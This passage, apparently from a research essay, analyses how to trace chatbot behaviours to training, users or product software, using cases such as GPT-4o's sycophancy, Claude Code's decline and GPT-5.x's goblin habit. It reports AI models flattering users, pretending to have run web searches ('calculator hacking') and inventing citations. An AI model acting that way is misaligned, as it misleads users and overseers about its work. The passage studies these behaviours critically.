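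A biased sample can still show a trend correctly if the bias stays the same, but a change in the bias can create a false trend. Suppose 2% of a million conversations have some pattern, and users rate 1% of conversations of every kind. The pattern then appears in 2% of the rated conversations. If users become twice as likely to rate conversations with the pattern, the sample will contain 400 of those and 9,800 others. The pattern's share rises to 3.9%, although it is no more common than before.

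Sharma and colleagues suggest this could have happened because fewer people complain about basic failures, such as broken code, as models improve, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the ratings. The monthly figures allow a rough check. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the sample in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If nothing else had changed, this would have increased every other kind of conversation's share by about a tenth, for example from 3% to 3.3%. Between May and August 2025, around the time of the sharp increase, thumbs-down ratings fell by only two percentage points, which would have increased the other shares by 2% or 3%. Fewer complaints therefore explain little of the jump by themselves. People may also have stopped giving a thumbs up to routine successes, which these figures wouldn't reveal. Software development did make up a declining share of the ratings.

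Comparing rated and unrated conversations from the same months would be the best way to settle this, but that is hard to do for 2024 because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time.

Time trends also make another analysis of the same data hard to interpret. To test whether people prefer conversations with disempowerment potential, Sharma and colleagues compared each domain's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. But any two series that both rise over 14 months will correlate strongly, and a rising series and a falling one will have a strong negative correlation. Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out such confounding.

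### The new models as a possible cause

The new Claude models may still have contributed to the rise. Sharma and colleagues argue that the release alone probably can't explain it, mainly because the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on release day. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, since users moving gradually from the old models to the new ones would also produce a gradual rise.

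Other evidence weakens the case that changes in the models caused the rise. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing too readily, yet Anthropic says this behaviour has been declining from one generation of models to the next. The tendency could have fallen while the recorded rate rose if users changed enough, or if Anthropic's measure of flattery misses the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged.

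Sharma and colleagues also tested one possible cause in training. Users had given conversations with disempowerment potential a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on people's preferences might encourage disempowering answers. The team assembled 360 artificial conversations designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, the kind of model that supplies a reward signal in RL, to select the highest-scoring answer. Selecting from a larger number of answers made little difference to how often the chosen one was disempowering. This reward signal apparently neither strongly encourages nor strongly discourages such answers. The test is limited because the prompts were artificial and selecting from finished answers is not the same as training a model on the scores.

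In the historical records, disempowerment potential became more common among rated conversations, and a shift in topics doesn't fully explain the increase. Anthropic says it "can't pinpoint why". Even if later work showed that Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 was responsible, we still wouldn't know which training stage to change.

### Replaying conversations through another model

Comparing models is much easier when they respond to the same conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to predict how often new models would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They took ChatGPT conversations from users who let their data be used to improve models, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then checked the answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as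 disallowed sexual content or lying about using a tool. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The team's production data show that it is risky to attribute every change in behaviour to a new model. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a single release than between successive releases. For the largest changes, the variation between releases was greater. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments contributed to the variation within a release, so that variation doesn't reflect changes in users alone.

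When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In one of the failures, the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, but fell from 56 to 38 in the replays. If the replays were accurate, GPT-5.2 was an improvement, and something about the users or the software caused the rise. But the replays ran on software that differed from the product's, so they may have been wrong.

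Such differences in software can matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which the team calls calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why the predictions were off, the team made two comparisons:

- They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 and compared the results with production. The model and the type of conversation were the same, so a large gap pointed to the software.
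- They compared those replays with GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period. The model and the software were the same, so a gap here pointed to the change in conversations.

Differences in software accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. If the software had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated the replayed answers differently from production, and says it has since fixed this. A change in software can evidently make a behaviour many times more or less common while the model's weights stay the same.

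Tools make replay even harder, because the files and websites that a model used may have changed. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using another model to imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool use. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

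Outside researchers can replay public conversations. OpenAI replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking. Williams and colleagues found that these replays predicted which of two models would misbehave less in real use about 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Comparing two models on them is fair, but the result may not match what current users would see.

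With good software and recent conversations, then, replay can show that one model has a habit more often than another. It does have a blind spot for habits that build up over a conversation, because the earlier answers come from the old model and only the last one is new. (In early tests, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the predictions.)

Replay, like an A/B test of two whole releases, measures the combined effect of everything that changed in training. Two released models can differ in every training stage, so replay doesn't show which stage caused a difference in their behaviour. It could isolate the effect of new SFT data, for example, only if the models differed in nothing else.

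### Editing one feature of a conversation

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated this with a system called CHIVE. They used it to study several open-weight models, mainly on WildChat prompts.

CHIVE collects 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a fixed yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour for the rest of the investigation. Claude then edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how much the behaviour's rate has changed. It usually makes 10 to 15 edits, some meant to rule out rival explanations. Finally, a separate check scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

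In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the result lies between 2 and 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to a and b and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

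This is strong evidence about a trigger, because the model, the software and the rest of the prompt were identical and the difference is far too large to be chance. Ordinary usage records could show at most that the mistake is more common in code with parameters named max and min, and such code may differ from other code in many ways.

Edits need care because one that looks small may change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues removed about 10% of the claims they had gathered to test prediction methods because the edit had changed more than one factor, and about another 10% because the effect didn't recur when a model made the same edit in its own way. They also warn that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, even when the measured effects are sound.

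Nothing yet seems to be a good substitute for running the edits. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change a behaviour, with and without tools for reading the target model's internal activity. None of the three tools they tested improved its predictions.

The method suits behaviour that occurs often on a particular prompt. If a habit appears once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 30 will contain no examples 97% of the time. Studying such a habit requires either many more answers or a prompt that brings it out more often. Usage records can help find that prompt, for instance by showing that the habit occurs mostly in answers to one kind of request.

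Identifying a trigger still doesn't show where in training the model learned to respond to it. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations don't cover the training data behind a behaviour. Gemma could have learned in pretraining that max and min usually mark the ends of a range. It could also have copied the mistake from example answers in SFT, or learned in RL to skip the arithmetic. The result of the renaming experiment would fit all three explanations.

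Knowing what triggers a behaviour makes it easier to guess its cause in training and to decide which data to search. Sometimes a description of the behaviour is enough for a good guess. Karvonen and colleagues discuss an earlier case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The reported cause was faulty fine-tuning data, in which prompts had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. When they gave models only a description of the behaviour, this cause was Claude Opus 4.1's first guess in nine of ten attempts, but Claude Opus 4.5's in only three of ten. Checking such a guess requires access to the training data or to models trained differently, and conversation records provide neither.

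## Three company investigations of unwanted behaviour

Companies that train chatbots can examine the training data, reward scores and product settings behind a habit, as well as conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI did so for three published postmortems, which are accounts written after something has gone wrong. They cover a coding tool that seemed to get worse, a model that flattered its users, and a model's habit of mentioning goblins.

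### Claude Code, March to April 2026

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent, forgot what it was doing and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widespread suspicion that Anthropic was short of computing power and rationing it. The company at first attributed the complaints to changes it had made to shorten waiting times and save tokens. On 23 April it published a fuller explanation, which traced them to three separate changes in the product.

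On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse. The company restored the higher default on 7 April. The bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Both problems affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. This line also affected Opus 4.7, which came out the same day. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

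| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Even on a single day, users had different experiences. On 30 March, someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing. Someone who kept the default would have found Claude less thorough all day, and someone who also returned to a session after a long lunch would have found it forgetful from then on. Together, reports from these users would look like one broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says it found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

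The company could quickly rule out the model's weights as the cause. Developers who connect their own software to Claude use the same models, and the company confirmed that they were unaffected, so the fault had to lie in the product.

Finding the bug took longer because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displays reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause. The bug probably also explains the complaints about usage limits. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of each conversation so that the next request takes less computation. The bug deleted old reasoning, which changed the text, so the copy no longer matched and every turn used more of the user's allowance. Engineers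 could read the faulty code, so there is little doubt about what the bug did, but it is much less clear how many of the complaints it caused.

### Removing one line of a prompt at a time

Anthropic identified the length limit as a problem through system prompt ablation, which means removing only one line from the prompt and running the same tests again. This requires no training, so a company can do it for every line.

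Several weeks of testing before the release had found no problems with the new line. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and in one of them the line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. This would have been hard to see in usage records because the line and Opus 4.7 were released on the same day. The ablation separated the line's effect from the new model's by testing the line on each model.

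Some doubt remains about the 3%. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines and tests it tried, or how much the scores vary when nothing changes. With dozens of comparisons, a few small drops will occur by chance, although chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop. Removing one line at a time can also miss the effect of overlapping instructions. If two lines both ask for short answers, deleting either one may change little. Anthropic says the length limit was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes", but doesn't identify those changes.

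A 3% drop also seems small beside what some users described. Nolan quotes the head of TrustedSec, a security company, whose team measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. That figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, so it isn't comparable with a score on Anthropic's test. The other two changes may also have done more harm than the length limit. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much each change contributed, or complaint rates before and after each fix. The rates for 10 to 15 April would be especially useful because none of the three faults was present then, at least for users with the latest version. An unusual number of complaints about those days would suggest a fourth cause.

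### One user's audit of 6,852 sessions

The best-known complaint appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributes the post to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. A programmer with the username benvanik (2026) also published the text, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and explained that Claude had written it from the programmer's own logs. The logs covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls.

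In the logs, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit it made until 12 February. Between 8 and 23 March it read only 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read. Its reasoning also seemed to get much shorter, from a median of about 2,200 characters to about 600. Claude Code stopped showing users the reasoning in early March, so the later figure is an estimate from the length of a signature stored with each piece of reasoning. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 where both were available. benvanik inferred that Anthropic was rationing Claude's thinking according to the load on its servers, and that hiding the reasoning had concealed this.

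Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to the launch of Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking with that model, letting it set how long it thinks.

The dates count against the audit's explanation. Claude Code began hiding the reasoning on 5 March, one day after Anthropic lowered the default effort, so either change could explain a decline in the following week. But the dates don't fit Anthropic's three changes well either, because most of the decline in the logs came earlier. Claude was already reading only 2.8 files per edit by the week of 16 February, and its estimated reasoning had shrunk by two-thirds by late February. The estimate hardly moved when the default effort fell, going from about 560 characters in the first days of March to 600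 later in the month. This makes sense if the affected sessions ran at maximum effort, as the audit's author said in the online discussion, because the new default would not have changed them.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) correctly concluded that the audit's symptoms closely match the three causes in the postmortem. But the timing suggests that much of the audit describes a different problem. Opus 4.6 introduced both new weights and a new way of allocating thinking, and either could have caused that problem.

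The programmer's way of working also changed. In February he or she ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. The percentages in the audit imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the bad one, so the comparison involves different amounts of work and probably different kinds. One of the audit's most striking figures is that a script that caught Claude trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the programmer wrote the script in response to such incidents, so it may not have been running in the good period.

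A company can use its internal records to test such explanations one session at a time. When another user sent in five session identifiers, bcherny looked them up and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version, while turns with long reasoning were correct. bcherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent in the sessions still got poor results. The postmortem, published about two weeks later, doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Anthropic may have ruled it out or may still have been investigating, and it has published no test that outsiders could use to determine which.

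### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. Within two days, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

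In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer postmortem of 2 May describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each "had looked beneficial individually", but its early assessment was that they may have produced the flattery together.

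The main suspected cause is the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that learns from their ratings may become more agreeable. OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one to the same prompt, and the existing reward scores the honest answer 0.20 higher. Adding a signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.12 reduces that lead to 0.08, so RL still makes honesty more probable. Another signal that favours flattery by the same amount would also be harmless by itself, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and RL starts to make flattery more probable. OpenAI hasn't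 published its actual scores or weights, so outsiders can't check whether something like this happened.

Memory is a less certain cause. OpenAI has seen cases in which a user's stored memories made flattery worse, but has no evidence that memory increases it in general. Memory could also make flattery worse even if training played no part.

### What the live tests and the rollback tested

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive results.

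The test could have revealed the problem if OpenAI had measured flattery. Instead, the company looked at signs of what users liked. This was a particularly poor check on an update that had just trained the model to get better ratings, because a model that had learned to flatter people into giving a thumbs up would have done well on it.

The rollback is fairly good evidence that the update caused the flattery. The complaints began when the new model arrived, and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. ChatGPT's users are very unlikely to have changed much within a week. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published how often each version flattered users, especially because the new system prompt had already removed much of the problem before the rollback began.

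But a rollback removes every part of an update at once, so it can't show which part was responsible. This one undid the new reward, the weaker influence of the old one, the changes to memory and the fresher data. The flattery would have stopped whether the thumbs data caused it alone, caused it only in combination with another change, or had nothing to do with it. The success of Sunday's prompt change doesn't identify the cause either, for the same reason that other fixes don't.

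OpenAI may have been able to learn more just by measuring flattery in models that had only one of the changes. It says it often tests many small adjustments independently before combining them, which suggests that it had such models, but it doesn't report measuring flattery in them. Those measurements might not have identified the cause, since each change in the example above looks harmless alone. To see what the thumbs data added to the final mixture, OpenAI would have had to repeat the whole update without that data.

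Other evidence makes the thumbs data a plausible cause. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts showed that rewarding a chatbot based on users' reactions can teach it an unwanted habit. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of commentary on the case, quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. This evidence supports OpenAI's decision to examine the thumbs data first, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from that data.

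### Goblins in the usage records

In November 2025, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the words "goblin" and "gremlin", after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words a few times asked the team checking the model's verbal tics to include them. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and that of "gremlin" by 52%.

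The numbers rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". All other responses together, 97.5% of the total, contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by its share of responses gives the relative rates:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

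A response from the Nerdy personality therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That seems right, but several other explanations would produce the same concentration. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, or use such words themselves, which the model then repeats. The Nerdy system prompt includes an instruction to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which could lead the model to mention goblins without any special training. Or a reward in training could have taught the model to mention them when given this prompt. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time.

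| Main cause of the concentration | Same users without the Nerdy prompt | Same users and prompt, but a model trained without the Nerdy reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' interests | Many goblins | Many goblins |
| The prompt's wording | Few | Many goblins |
| A reward linked to the prompt | Few | Few |

OpenAI nearly made the change in the middle column when it retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. The drop makes it unlikely that users' interests were the main cause. It doesn't show whether the prompt's wording or the reward was responsible, because in either case goblins would be rare once the prompt was gone. The experiment in the last column would distinguish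 between the two, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

Other usage evidence came from outside OpenAI. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reported that people had noticed an instruction in Codex, the company's coding tool, not to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or any other creature unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". LM Arena, a site that sends its own users' prompts to many companies' models, then published a chart of creature words in answers from successive GPT models. LM Arena doesn't instruct the models to avoid goblins, so the chart showed that the habit also existed outside ChatGPT and its personality settings.

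People proposed many causes, including human raters who liked goblins and heavy training on programming problems. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes an attempt to test them shortly before OpenAI published its findings. The test put a few short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. When asked to name a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. *Goblin Mode* takes the general lack of goblins as evidence against a cause in training from human feedback and leans towards an effect of coding personas. But most of the questions asked for a single word, so the answers could not include a metaphor, and ten answers are too few to detect a rare habit.

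### The reward behind the Nerdy personality

OpenAI could also examine the rollouts and scores from RL. It used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. One reward signal, which the company had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the rollouts containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

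This comparison avoids the confounding in the usage records because each pair of rollouts came from the same task, so differences between users or their questions can't explain the gap in scores. But the rollouts with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to that rather than to the word. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the text again. The distinction matters less for how the habit spread, because RL raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring rollout. A word that usually appears in playful answers will therefore become more common when those answers score well.

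The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the preference but not its strength. It would take at least 21 datasets to produce that figure, with 16 in favour of creatures. If each dataset had an even chance of going either way, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. OpenAI picked this signal because it stood out from the others, so a chance result is somewhat more likely than that. The pattern is probably still real, but a consistent, tiny preference might have had little effect. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference in scores was or how much weight the signal had in the total reward.

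### How goblins spread to other answers

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but a third of the goblin mentions appeared in responses without it. To see whether the habit had spread, OpenAI tracked mentions during training both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had gone from 1% of responses to 3%, mentions without it might have gone from 0.01% to 0.03%.

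OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. This is reasonable, because both kinds of answer come from the same weights. But mentions would also have risen in parallel if some other part of training had encouraged goblins everywhere. The comparison had no control, which would be the same training run without the Nerdy reward. If mentions had stayed flat in that run, the case for transfer would be very strong.

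A later experiment with small open models shows that such transfer can happen but doesn't always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used SFT to teach models to include the word "Goblin" in every answer. They trained a separate model under each of 15 system prompts, then tested each model under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it mostly appeared only under the prompt used in training.

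Zhao and colleagues think the difference depends on how close a prompt is to the model's default persona, the assistant it plays without special instructions. They measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt. Across goblins and three other behaviours, habits taught under more distant prompts spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

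Earlier training also affected how far a habit spread. In a test with three of the prompts, the models used the word more often under the training prompt than under others, by an average of 63.5 percentage points. The gap was only 4.8 points if a model had already learned the goblin habit without a system prompt, which is unsurprising because the habit was already part of its default behaviour. But earlier training on a different behaviour, again without a system prompt, also made later habits spread more. Chatbots go through many rounds of training, so a habit taught under one personality could plausibly spread to the others. The evidence for OpenAI's case is indirect, because these models were small, learned through SFT instead of RL, and saw the word in every training example.

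### From rollouts to the next model's training data

OpenAI also describes how the habit can pass from one training stage to another. RL rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to mention goblins, so the model mentions them more often in its rollouts. When the company reuses those rollouts as example answers in SFT, a model learns to imitate them and becomes more likely to mention goblins before RL begins. RL can then reinforce the word again, more easily because more answers contain it.

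A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data supports part of this account. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that seemed to be part of the same habit. Most mentions of frogs were justified. The search shows that GPT-5.5 had creature words to imitate, but OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were, how that number compares with ordinary text, or how many came from rollouts that the Nerdy reward had favoured. Experiments on teacher models have shown more directly that a model can pick up traits from another model's answers.

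If the loop worked as OpenAI describes, more than one training stage may have caused the behaviour. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5 might find the goblins after SFT and conclude that RL did not contribute to them.

Users could never choose the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. So the further rise can't have come from people choosing Nerdy or from its system prompt. The rise fits the loop well, but it doesn't prove that SFT data was the cause. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the problem, so the Nerdy reward may have affected it too, and it differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways. OpenAI added the instruction to Codex to suppress the habit, so Codex conversations after that point contain fewer mentions of goblins than they otherwise would.

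### How strong the case against the reward is

OpenAI has good evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured goblins, and RL makes favoured answers more common. This would explain why goblins were concentrated in Nerdy responses and became more common during training. The reward was therefore probably an important cause of the goblins in GPT-5.4, and removing it was sensible.

It is much harder to say how important the reward was, because OpenAI hasn't reported training a comparison model without it. Goblins might have become almost as common anyway, through the Nerdy prompt, another reward or older training data. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI didn't give absolute rates or confidence intervals, or estimate how much the prompt, the reward, the SFT data and users who imitate the model each contributed. The cause of the original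 175% rise therefore remains the least certain part of the story. OpenAI discovered the link to the Nerdy personality only with GPT-5.4, and it doesn't say whether the same reward had already shaped GPT-5.1.

The fix won't provide the missing comparison, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. If later models stop mentioning goblins, either change could be the reason. Rerunning GPT-5.4's RL from the same starting checkpoint, with only the Nerdy reward removed, would measure the reward's effect on that model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI would also need to vary the SFT data separately, because by then the goblin mentions could have come from either the SFT data or RL.

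## Comparing checkpoints saved between training stages

Several developers of open models publish the checkpoints saved between training stages, so anyone can give the same test to a model before and after each stage. The results show during which stage a behaviour appeared, and getting them only requires running existing models. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI hasn't released its intermediate checkpoints.

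### The same test for every checkpoint

A researcher takes the base, SFT, preference-optimised and RL checkpoints of one model family, sends them all the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and has one grader check every answer. The change across stage $s$ is the checkpoint increment:

$$\Delta_s = \gamma(x, \theta_{\text{after } s}) - \gamma(x, \theta_{\text{before } s})$$

As before, $\gamma$ is a measure of behaviour. Changes in the user mix or the product software can't explain an increment in $\gamma$, because the test involves neither.

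Detecting a change in a rare habit requires many answers from each checkpoint. If a habit occurs in 1% of 1,000 answers from one checkpoint and 2% of 1,000 from the next, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, so there may be no increase. With the same rates in 10,000 answers from each, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.3 points. Sampling several answers per prompt helps, but answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so adding new prompts usually helps more.

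These intervals do not account for chance differences between training runs, because there is usually only one run of each stage to test. Huang and Cai (2026) point out this limitation in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, where their intervals cover only variation between questions.

### Prompting a base model

Base models are the hardest to test fairly because they may continue a question with more questions, as if writing an exam paper, instead of answering it.

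Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared models before and after further training, in nearly 30 pairs, to see what they had forgotten. They gave base models a few worked examples to teach the answer format, and cut off the output once it contained an answer. Instruction-tuned models got only a request to reason step by step. This gave each model a prompt that suited it, but it meant that both the prompt and the training differed between checkpoints. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent gain may come from the prompt bringing out knowledge the model already had. Failure to follow the prompt can also look like forgetting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had large apparent losses in many subjects, but its answers showed that it was mostly failing to follow the prompt, and it sometimes produced random text in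 several languages.

Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right both before and after a stage. The unchanged average would hide any forgetting, so Harmon and colleagues count the questions that go from right to wrong. They assume that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know, which gives one lucky guess for every three unlucky ones. If 40% of answers are wrong before the stage, another 13.3% must be lucky guesses. If 40% of those lucky answers are wrong after the stage, guessing alone would account for 5.3% of all questions going from right to wrong. If the observed figure were 15%, the model would really have forgotten the answers to about 9.7% of the questions.

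To check the effect of formatting, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, ran every checkpoint, base and chat, both with the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's) and with plain text. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour they were studying. They also read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model, so they didn't need a grader. They still had to leave OLMo 2's base model out of their two-turn test because it stopped answering with a letter.

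### Invented citations

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared checkpoints to find out where invented references come from. Naboulsi preregistered the study, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model. The study used twelve checkpoints, with a base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoint from each of three families: OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, Tülu 3 with 8 billion, and Tülu 3 with 70 billion. Tülu 3 is the Allen Institute's post-training of Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Closed commercial models were unsuitable because their developers don't offer base versions, so outsiders can't compare the models before and after post-training.

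The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but obscure ones, and 100 had no correct citation. Every checkpoint answered every question with each of four prompts. One contained only the question, one also requested at least two citations, one allowed the model to express uncertainty, and one requested a longer answer without mentioning sources.

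This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software searched scholarly and legal databases for each citation, and a language model with web search checked those the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as a fabrication if it contained at least one invented citation.

On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. Most of the rise had happened by the end of SFT. Naboulsi estimates that the odds of a fabrication were 10 times the base model's after SFT and 17 times after DPO, and the last stage added nothing further.

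The base models rarely cite anything, so their low rate of invented citations doesn't show that they cite more accurately. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final model.

The clearest result came from changing the prompt while keeping the model fixed.

| Share of answers with an invented citation | Question only | Citations requested | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
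| Base checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. People who ask for citations may also get longer answers, which have more room for invented citations. The fourth prompt tested this by asking for a longer answer. That raised the post-trained models' rate by only about 11 points, 28.4 points less than asking for citations did.

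Those figures use a corrected scoring. The preregistered version accepted any citation that the databases seemed to confirm, but a hand check of 20 such citations found only 12 valid. Naboulsi therefore had 6,852 of them checked again. Under the original scoring, the two gaps are 33.5 and 12.6 points, so the correction greatly changes their size but not their direction.

When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the gap fell from 47.8 points to 41.5. Alibaba released one of them, Qwen2.5-72B, as a base model, but it behaved much like a finished chatbot, fabricating in 47.8% of its answers to the plain question and 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model may have been trained on instruction data before its release, as Olmo 3's base model was during midtraining.

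### Whether the reward was to blame

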